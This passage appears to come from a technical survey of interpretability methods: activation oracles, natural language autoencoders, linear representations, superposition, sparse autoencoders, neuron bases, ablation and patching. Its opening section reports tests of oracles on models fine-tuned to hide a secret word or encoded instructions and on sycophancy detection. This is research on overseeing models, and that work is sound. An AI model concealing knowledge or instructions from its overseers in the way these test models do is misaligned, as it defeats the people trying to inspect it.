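The oracles were validated on models with secrets that never appeared in the prompt. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, based on the logit lens. In a test with hidden encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles were weaker on invented biographies. For the open models, they recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, although the models themselves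 could state over 80% when asked directly.

An oracle can also answer correctly without reading anything deep in the activations. It may reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, a problem called text inversion, or it may rely on facts it learned in its own training. Li and colleagues tested both possibilities using an earlier method of the same kind. On six types of factual question, a Llama verbalizer (a model that puts activations into words) averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary copy of Llama that was given only the text. They then trained a verbalizer on facts about fictional people that the model under study had never learned. The verbalizer gave those facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute, so it was attributing facts from its own training to the other model.

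A LessWrong post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test for text inversion. A model worked on maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. The testers gave the oracle activations from neutral phrases that appeared in both versions, such as "That means we only need to". Although the model's situation differed between versions, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly named the missing information. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a conference paper, adds that the oracles are often too vague to be proved wrong and hallucinate confidently when pushed to be specific.

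Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to the scoring in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). The Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy on one sycophancy test was 50%, but the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits still separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring can't explain all the poor results, since the AUROC was only 0.60 on the LessWrong post's own sycophancy test, which had 20 prompts.

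Bauer and colleagues also improved the training, mainly with questions about what a model will write next that are hard to answer from the text so far. Their benchmark score, adjusted so that guessing gets 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, though they call the gains in capability marginal. Asking the same question ten times also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Answers that at least eight of ten samples agreed on were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases reached that level of agreement. Oracles trained further on specific tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. A probe is therefore the better first choice for a fixed question with enough labelled examples, while oracles make more sense for open-ended questions.

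An oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

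Oracles need training questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description $z$, and the second tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average error

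$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the second model. Both begin with some training on text summaries, because without it the descriptions could degenerate into garbled text that still allowed good reconstruction. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Several kinds of check provide evidence that the descriptions are informative. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit" as an upcoming rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's stream. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". In another case, an early version of the model answered an English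 prompt in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as references to a king who doesn't appear in the text. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training goal allows such errors, because a description succeeds if it contains enough information to pick out the right activation, and a false description can do that. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still points to the right region of activation space. On average, deleting true statements harms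 reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the difference too noisy to check individual claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide mixed evidence on the objection that verbalizers only repeat what a text-only model could say. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence against the objection, at least for this model. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone, which leaves less for the descriptions to add.

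Their training curves support Šekrst and Geld's concern. Results on all the evaluations improved in the first 100 steps, but the descriptions then became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods the model used in mental arithmetic, while reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true statements and penalized false ones made the descriptions more accurate but somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the experimenters had injected. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

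*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the readout easier to inspect by first reconstructing the source text from the activation, then having a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction. A user can compare the reconstruction with the real prompt and see where an answer came from. Because the method works by turning the activation back into input text, it is better suited to showing how much of the input the activation preserves than to finding conclusions the model has drawn but not written down.

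## Choosing the units in which to describe a representation

A probe reads one property from an activation vector, and the analyst has to think of that property in advance. To explain the whole vector, the analyst has to divide it into parts and find out what each part means. Researchers mainly use four kinds of part: neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and manifolds. SAE features are directions that a second network finds without labels, and manifolds are curves or surfaces along which a quantity such as a date varies. Within the same layer, parts of one kind can each have a clear meaning while parts of another kind mix several.

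### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

The argument for using directions as units depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which is the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. If positive sentiment has a direction $v$ of length 1, an analyst can measure it in an activation $h$ with the dot product $h \cdot v$, strengthen it by adding a positive multiple of $v$, and remove it by subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $v$.

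Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and several exist. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't show that the others lack one. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset for each claim, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

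Much of the evidence for linear representations comes from probes, but some interventions also show that a direction affects the output. In Claude 3 Sonnet, increasing the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model mention the bridge more in its answers. A study of Llama 2 found directions for gender, plural forms and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Some mathematical arguments also predict linear representations, but they cover only the step from the last layer's vector to the output, not the middle layers.

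Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. "Linear" can mean that changing a feature always shifts the activation by the same vector, that a linear probe can read the feature, that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, or that the feature occupies a subspace of one or more dimensions. Rewriting the network in other coordinates without changing what it computes affects these claims differently.

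Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a programmer multiplies the first by 10 and divides the matching weights in the next layer by 10. The network still computes the same function. A shift of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the shift and the probe falls from 1 to 0.20.

Transformers have this freedom inside their attention heads. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention weight unchanged but generally changes the angles between queries. Those angles therefore depend on which of many equivalent parameterizations is used. The residual stream stays the same, so this objection doesn't rule out comparing angles there.

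Yao and colleagues also discuss a well-known study of refusal that computed a vector as the difference between two average activations. The study added this vector at full length and, in a separate intervention, removed its direction from the activations. Both interventions worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. However, they support different claims, because only the first depends on the vector's length. Yao and colleagues accept both results and ask only that researchers state which claim each one supports.

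### More features than dimensions

If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers could represent at most 4,096 features. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more than that by letting the directions overlap. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

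The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. The next layer computes each feature's value by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

| Active features | Activation | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

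A single active feature is recovered exactly, two are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together. Features interfere less in larger spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 in magnitude, so each active feature disturbs the others very little, though the disturbance grows as more features become active.

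Individual numbers are hard to interpret in this scheme. In the example, the first number is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the other two features. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic, and superposition became the leading explanation for such neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone. It turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

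$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimizes

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over many activations. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes active features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. The analyst then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

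SAEs need no labels, so they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. But the loss doesn't depend on what the network does with its activations. In the example with three features, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), which also has length 1. An SAE with room for a fourth feature can represent the pair by that single direction at strength 1, which reduces the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. The dictionary then contains a combined feature even if the network treats its two parts separately.

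SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the output of one of the best SAEs of the time usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. SAEs also find some readable features in networks with random weights, so readable labels alone are weak evidence that a dictionary describes what the network learned.

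### Circles, helices and other curves

Some quantities don't fit along a single direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days of the week and the months arranged in circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. With Monday as day 0, an idealized circle places day $k$ at

$$h_k = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right) u + \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right) v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions. A reading along $u$ alone is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell them apart. With both directions, every day has its own place, and a rotation by three steps takes any day to the one three days later, including Saturday to Tuesday.

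Numbers have both a size and repeating digits, which a helix can represent together. A simple one adds a straight axis to a circle:

$$h(n) = n\,s + \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right) u + \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{10}\right) v$$

Here 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circle because they end in the same digit, but at different heights along $s$. Researchers have found spiral representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.

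An SAE tends to cover a curve with many features, each active on a short stretch of it. Each feature may have an accurate label, such as "around 1970", but a list of these labels doesn't show that the features together represent one continuous quantity.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looks for the whole curve. An ordinary linear probe for release dates predicts only the year. Modell's Manifold Probe learns which functions of the year a linear probe can predict well, such as one that is high only for the 1970s, and finds the direction in the activations for each function. Together, these functions and directions trace out the curve. The method still uses labelled data and assumes that the contributions of different concepts add up, as they do in superposition.

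Modell applied it to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Linear readouts of layer 16 could approximately separate the decades, and they predicted some functions of the date more accurately than they predicted the date itself. In a similar analysis of 17,381 places in the United States, linear readouts could separate many of the states. Adding vectors that followed the time curve shifted the release years the model gave for songs, films and books. This is evidence that the curve affects the output, which a good fit alone wouldn't show.

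Some features are represented as curves, so not every feature has a single direction. These curves are still compatible with broader forms of the linear hypothesis, because a circle lies in a plane and Modell's method reads its curves using only linear functions of the activation.

### Comparing numbers along straight lines

Finding that activations lie on a curve doesn't show that the network uses the curve's shape. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* by asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger number in each of 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. In a PCA plot, the activations for these numbers lay on a curve, but patching a single direction from one prompt into another was enough to change the model's answers.

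They traced the comparison through three layers. After layer 13, one direction encodes the size of the first number $y_1$ at its own position. An attention head in layer 14 copies this information to the position of the second number $y_2$, where the model adds it to what is already there:

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$$

The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular, so each pair of numbers has its own point on a plane, and a straight line separates the pairs in which $y_1$ is larger from the others. Some neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results, after which a single direction encodes which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 neurons that make this comparison, six in each layer. Holding these neurons fixed made patching the plane much less effective.

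That final direction encodes the position of the larger number, not its value. When Hindupur and colleagues patched activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model output 3 because the patch made it select the first number.

Here, "linear" means that each number varies along one direction. Equal steps in the number don't have to produce equal steps along that direction, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be nonlinear. The two numbers in each pair had different first digits, so the main experiments didn't test comparisons such as 31 with 39. Hindupur and colleagues found a similar procedure for three numbers, but they limit their conclusion to comparison. Other tasks may depend on the curve itself, as in a study of how a model counts characters to decide where to break a line.

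### Fitting straight and curved parts together

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, try to describe both kinds of structure in one geometry. They write an activation as a sum of ordinary feature directions $c_j$ with positive strengths $a_j$ and points $p_r$ on curved manifolds:

$$h = \sum_j a_j c_j + \sum_r p_r$$

To separate the two sums, they use the tangent, the set of directions in which an activation can move while staying among the values the network produces. A feature that varies only in strength moves along a ray from the origin, so its vector lies in the tangent. On a circle centred on the origin, the vector from the origin to any point is perpendicular to the tangent. Projecting an activation onto its tangent therefore keeps the straight features and removes the circular ones.

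Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network with 16 dimensions, which had to add numbers modulo 53 and also reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used two circles to do the addition. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations preserved the list almost perfectly but reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part preserved addition but badly damaged the list. They also trained an SAE with 28 features, of which 22 divided up the surface formed by the two circles and the other six handled the list.

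These results are clean, but the case was favourable. The circles and the list needed only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so superposition was unnecessary, and the circles were almost perfect. The projection also depends on where the origin is. For example, a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) passes through (3, 1), where its tangent is horizontal. Projecting (3, 1) onto the tangent direction gives (3, 0), so the method would classify nearly the whole vector as straight. Mackey and colleagues describe the projection as a heuristic for this kind of reason.

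One study found that most of the readable content in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters lay in the tangent part, except in some tasks with known curved structure. The study measured readability with a method related to the logit lens, so the finding may not extend to content that a list of tokens can't express.

### The dispute over neurons

An analyst doesn't have to train anything to find a network's neurons. They also have a stronger claim to be natural units than the numbers in the residual stream, because the feed-forward block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so nobody can rotate them freely without changing the computation. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is

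$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\, u$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the stream, and SiLU is a function that is close to zero for very negative $g$ and close to $g$ for large positive $g$. The neuron then adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the stream. A positive $a$ adds the vector and a negative $a$ subtracts it. Different text can trigger each sign, so some researchers treat the two signs as separate "poles" of the neuron.

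In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. The main example of polysemanticity was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped publish the original work on that network, now attributes its unreadable late layers to architectural flaws and weak tools. He judges 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons to be easily interpretable in a network of the same size, trained on the same data, that has later architectural improvements.

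Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because neurons grow from one pattern into related ones during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how many weak activations count and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and offers the number only as a rough guide. The figure also describes neurons one at a time, so a network could score 90% even if nobody understood how its neurons work together.

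According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model produces an answer.

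Three weeks after these objections appeared, Goodfire published experiments that partly answer Potts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Only a small share of the neurons in those experts therefore matter much for any one token, though this doesn't show that each important neuron has a single meaning.

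To study meaning, Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated their effect, though some were polysemantic. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for a neuron that responds to something specific, such as Colorado, because random text rarely mentions it. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the real neuron was turned off, the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. All these results are best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues report are also the ones the model depends on most.

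### How the number of neurons changes with model size

The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it reports how many of the strongest neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed still rose, because the larger models have so many more of them.

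| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The measurement is also less favourable for the Qwen model that Goodfire tested when the shared expert, a block that processes every token, is included. Tigges and colleagues left this block untouched. Under their rule, including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12%.

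These counts suggest that a complete account of one token gets longer as models grow, even if every neuron in it has a clear label. The counts don't test Cammarata's main claim, that the labels are clear, which inneratom-ai plan to study separately. A particular answer may need far fewer neurons than the average token does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of at most 128 neurons that were necessary and sufficient for a behaviour within at least one layer. Such groups passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, including examples of grammatical agreement and arithmetic. For the other prompts, the method found no group that small.

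### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked whether a learned dictionary mostly contains things that neurons don't, as it should if neurons and learned features were competing units of description. They examined 13 public transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron.

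In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, features that matched neurons made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 32,000 features from different random starts, roughly 94% of these features reappeared in another run, compared with about 9% of the others.

This makes it risky to treat every transcoder feature as something the network itself uses, though the remaining features can still be useful. Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired on its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Features that match neurons were rare in early layers, and neurons became harder to interpret than transcoder features when the examples included weaker activations.

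The comparison also shows that reconstructing a block's output accurately is a different goal from preserving the model's predictions, though the SAE loss doesn't distinguish them. Transcoders reproduced the block's output more accurately, but a model that used only the strongest neurons, plus a small trained correction, made predictions closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore has little effect on behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that analysts can trace a model's computation through neurons as sparsely as through SAE features.

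### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons only by the text that activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, although the inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, which this figure doesn't count.

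Superposition may also be common in one part of a transformer and rare in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream but not among feed-forward neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and partly because compression is more necessary in the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each communicate through a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If Linsefors is right, neurons are good units for describing a feed-forward block, but the stream between blocks still has to be described with directions, SAEs or manifolds.

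There are two other reasons to be cautious about making neurons the default everywhere. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image network, the most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons and were easier for people to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that results depend on the prompts researchers choose. Neurons that look simple on ordinary text may behave differently in the unusual situations that safety researchers care about most.

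*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained tools on practical tasks in open models. Neurons selected without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did.

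## Testing whether encoded information is used

Probes, PCA plots and learned features describe what an activation vector contains, but a network can carry information that never affects its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing. This is plausible in a transformer because the residual stream keeps whatever earlier layers added unless a later layer cancels it.

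Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers,

$$h = (3a,\ 0.5b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The rest of the network computes the score $S = 2h_2 = b$. The two numbers have variances of 9 and 0.25, so the first principal component lies along the first number and holds 9/9.25, or 97%, of the variance. A plot of this component shows two neat clusters, and a linear probe reads $a$ with perfect accuracy. But changing $a$ has no effect on the output, which depends entirely on the other 3% of the variance. A probe also reads $b$ perfectly, so probe accuracy can't show which of the two the network uses.

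### Variance and importance

Trained networks can similarly represent two properties very unequally even when they use both. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify inputs by two independent properties, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (highly nonlinear). The network classified new inputs perfectly on both. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although the output depended on both in the same way. The leading principal components separated the inputs by the easy property but barely by the hard one.

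Representational similarity analysis was misleading for the same reason. It scored the network that computed both properties as very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. It also scored networks trained on the same hard tasks as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Using these scores to find networks that compute the same thing would have matched networks that compute different things.

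The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed it. Networks can also represent a hard property in several ways that no linear map converts into one another, which spreads its variance over more directions. A different similarity measure may not help. One that gives every direction equal weight would amplify noise, since all but two directions in this network's last layer have no effect on its output.

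Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on data without decrypting it, as an extreme example of how much a system's representations can differ from its computation. Each step turns encrypted values into new encrypted values, which decrypt to the result the ordinary computation would have at that point. A linear probe could find nothing in such a system, even though every step depends on the hidden information. The method is too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason trained networks tend to have simpler representations.

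They still think representations are worth analyzing. The easy property does affect the network's behaviour, and the network trained on both tasks resembles the easy-only networks because it shares part of their computation. But they worry that the analysis will be incomplete. Interventions give stronger evidence, but analysts usually choose what to intervene on using PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a property that accounts for little of the variance in the representations.

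### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The usual quality scores for SAE features can also mislead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so a word never had the same vector twice.

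A language model described each feature based on text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature. For the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

An SAE can score well on a random network because the network still gives the same word similar activations each time. The SAE can therefore find a feature for that word, and "fires on this word" is an easy description to get right. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few. They claim only that the usual scores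 can't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the network. They fixed either its feature directions or its encoder weights at random values, or allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on real language models:

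| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is an intervention, so even successful edits don't prove that an SAE has found the network's own features. But one "partly random" version still allows a lot of learning. It keeps each direction's cosine similarity to its random start at 0.8 or more, so the direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction perpendicular to that start.

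Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the frequent ones.

### Ablation

To test whether a network uses something, an analyst can remove it. For ablation, the analyst records the output on a set of prompts, runs the same prompts again with part of the activation removed at one layer, and compares the outputs. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of SAE features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, the new activation is

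$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} f_i d_i$$

In the example with two numbers, removing the first leaves the score unchanged, while removing the second sets it to 0. The analyst should also remove random features as a control, since almost any damage can change an output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied this test to a published truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. The model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

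Removing the features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't just a sign of a broken model. The comparison favored the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output much more than removing the shared ones did.

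Ablation can create activations that the network never produces. In the example, ablation sets the second number to 0, although its natural values are only 0.5 and −0.5. Researchers often substitute the average over many prompts instead, but here that average is also 0. Later layers can respond to such values in ways that reveal little about how the network normally works.

Ablation can also have the opposite problem, making an important part look unimportant because other parts compensate for its loss. Some later components are normally inactive and take over when an earlier one is missing. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", and a later head adds 1.5 only when the first is removed. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Removing both heads together would reveal the backup, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly. The self-repair in softmax described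 earlier has a similar effect within a single head.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt, so the new value at least comes from a real run. To find where a model represents the country in "The capital of France is", an analyst can do the following:

1. Run the France prompt and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Run the same prompt with "Italy" and record the logit difference $\Delta = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$.
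3. Run the Italy prompt again with the saved activation in place of its own, and measure $\Delta$ again.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two prompts the patch restores:

$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Italy}}}{\Delta_{\text{France}} - \Delta_{\text{Italy}}}$$

If $\Delta$ is 5 for France, −5 for Italy and 1 after patching, the patch restores 60% of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information matters. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate these effects without a separate run for each one.

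If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, patching every position of a layer always restores exactly 100%, because everything the later layers receive then comes from the France run. This result therefore can't show where the country is encoded. Patching only some positions mixes the two runs and can restore more than 100%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a case in a Pythia model where patching two words of a film review restored about 120%.

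An analyst can also patch a single direction $v$ of length 1. With $h_A$ from the France run and $h_B$ from the Italy run, the patched activation is

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Combining parts of two real activations can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that several common methods, including SAE reconstruction, shift activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways the network doesn't normally use.

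### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching a direction can give the right answer through the wrong pathway. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

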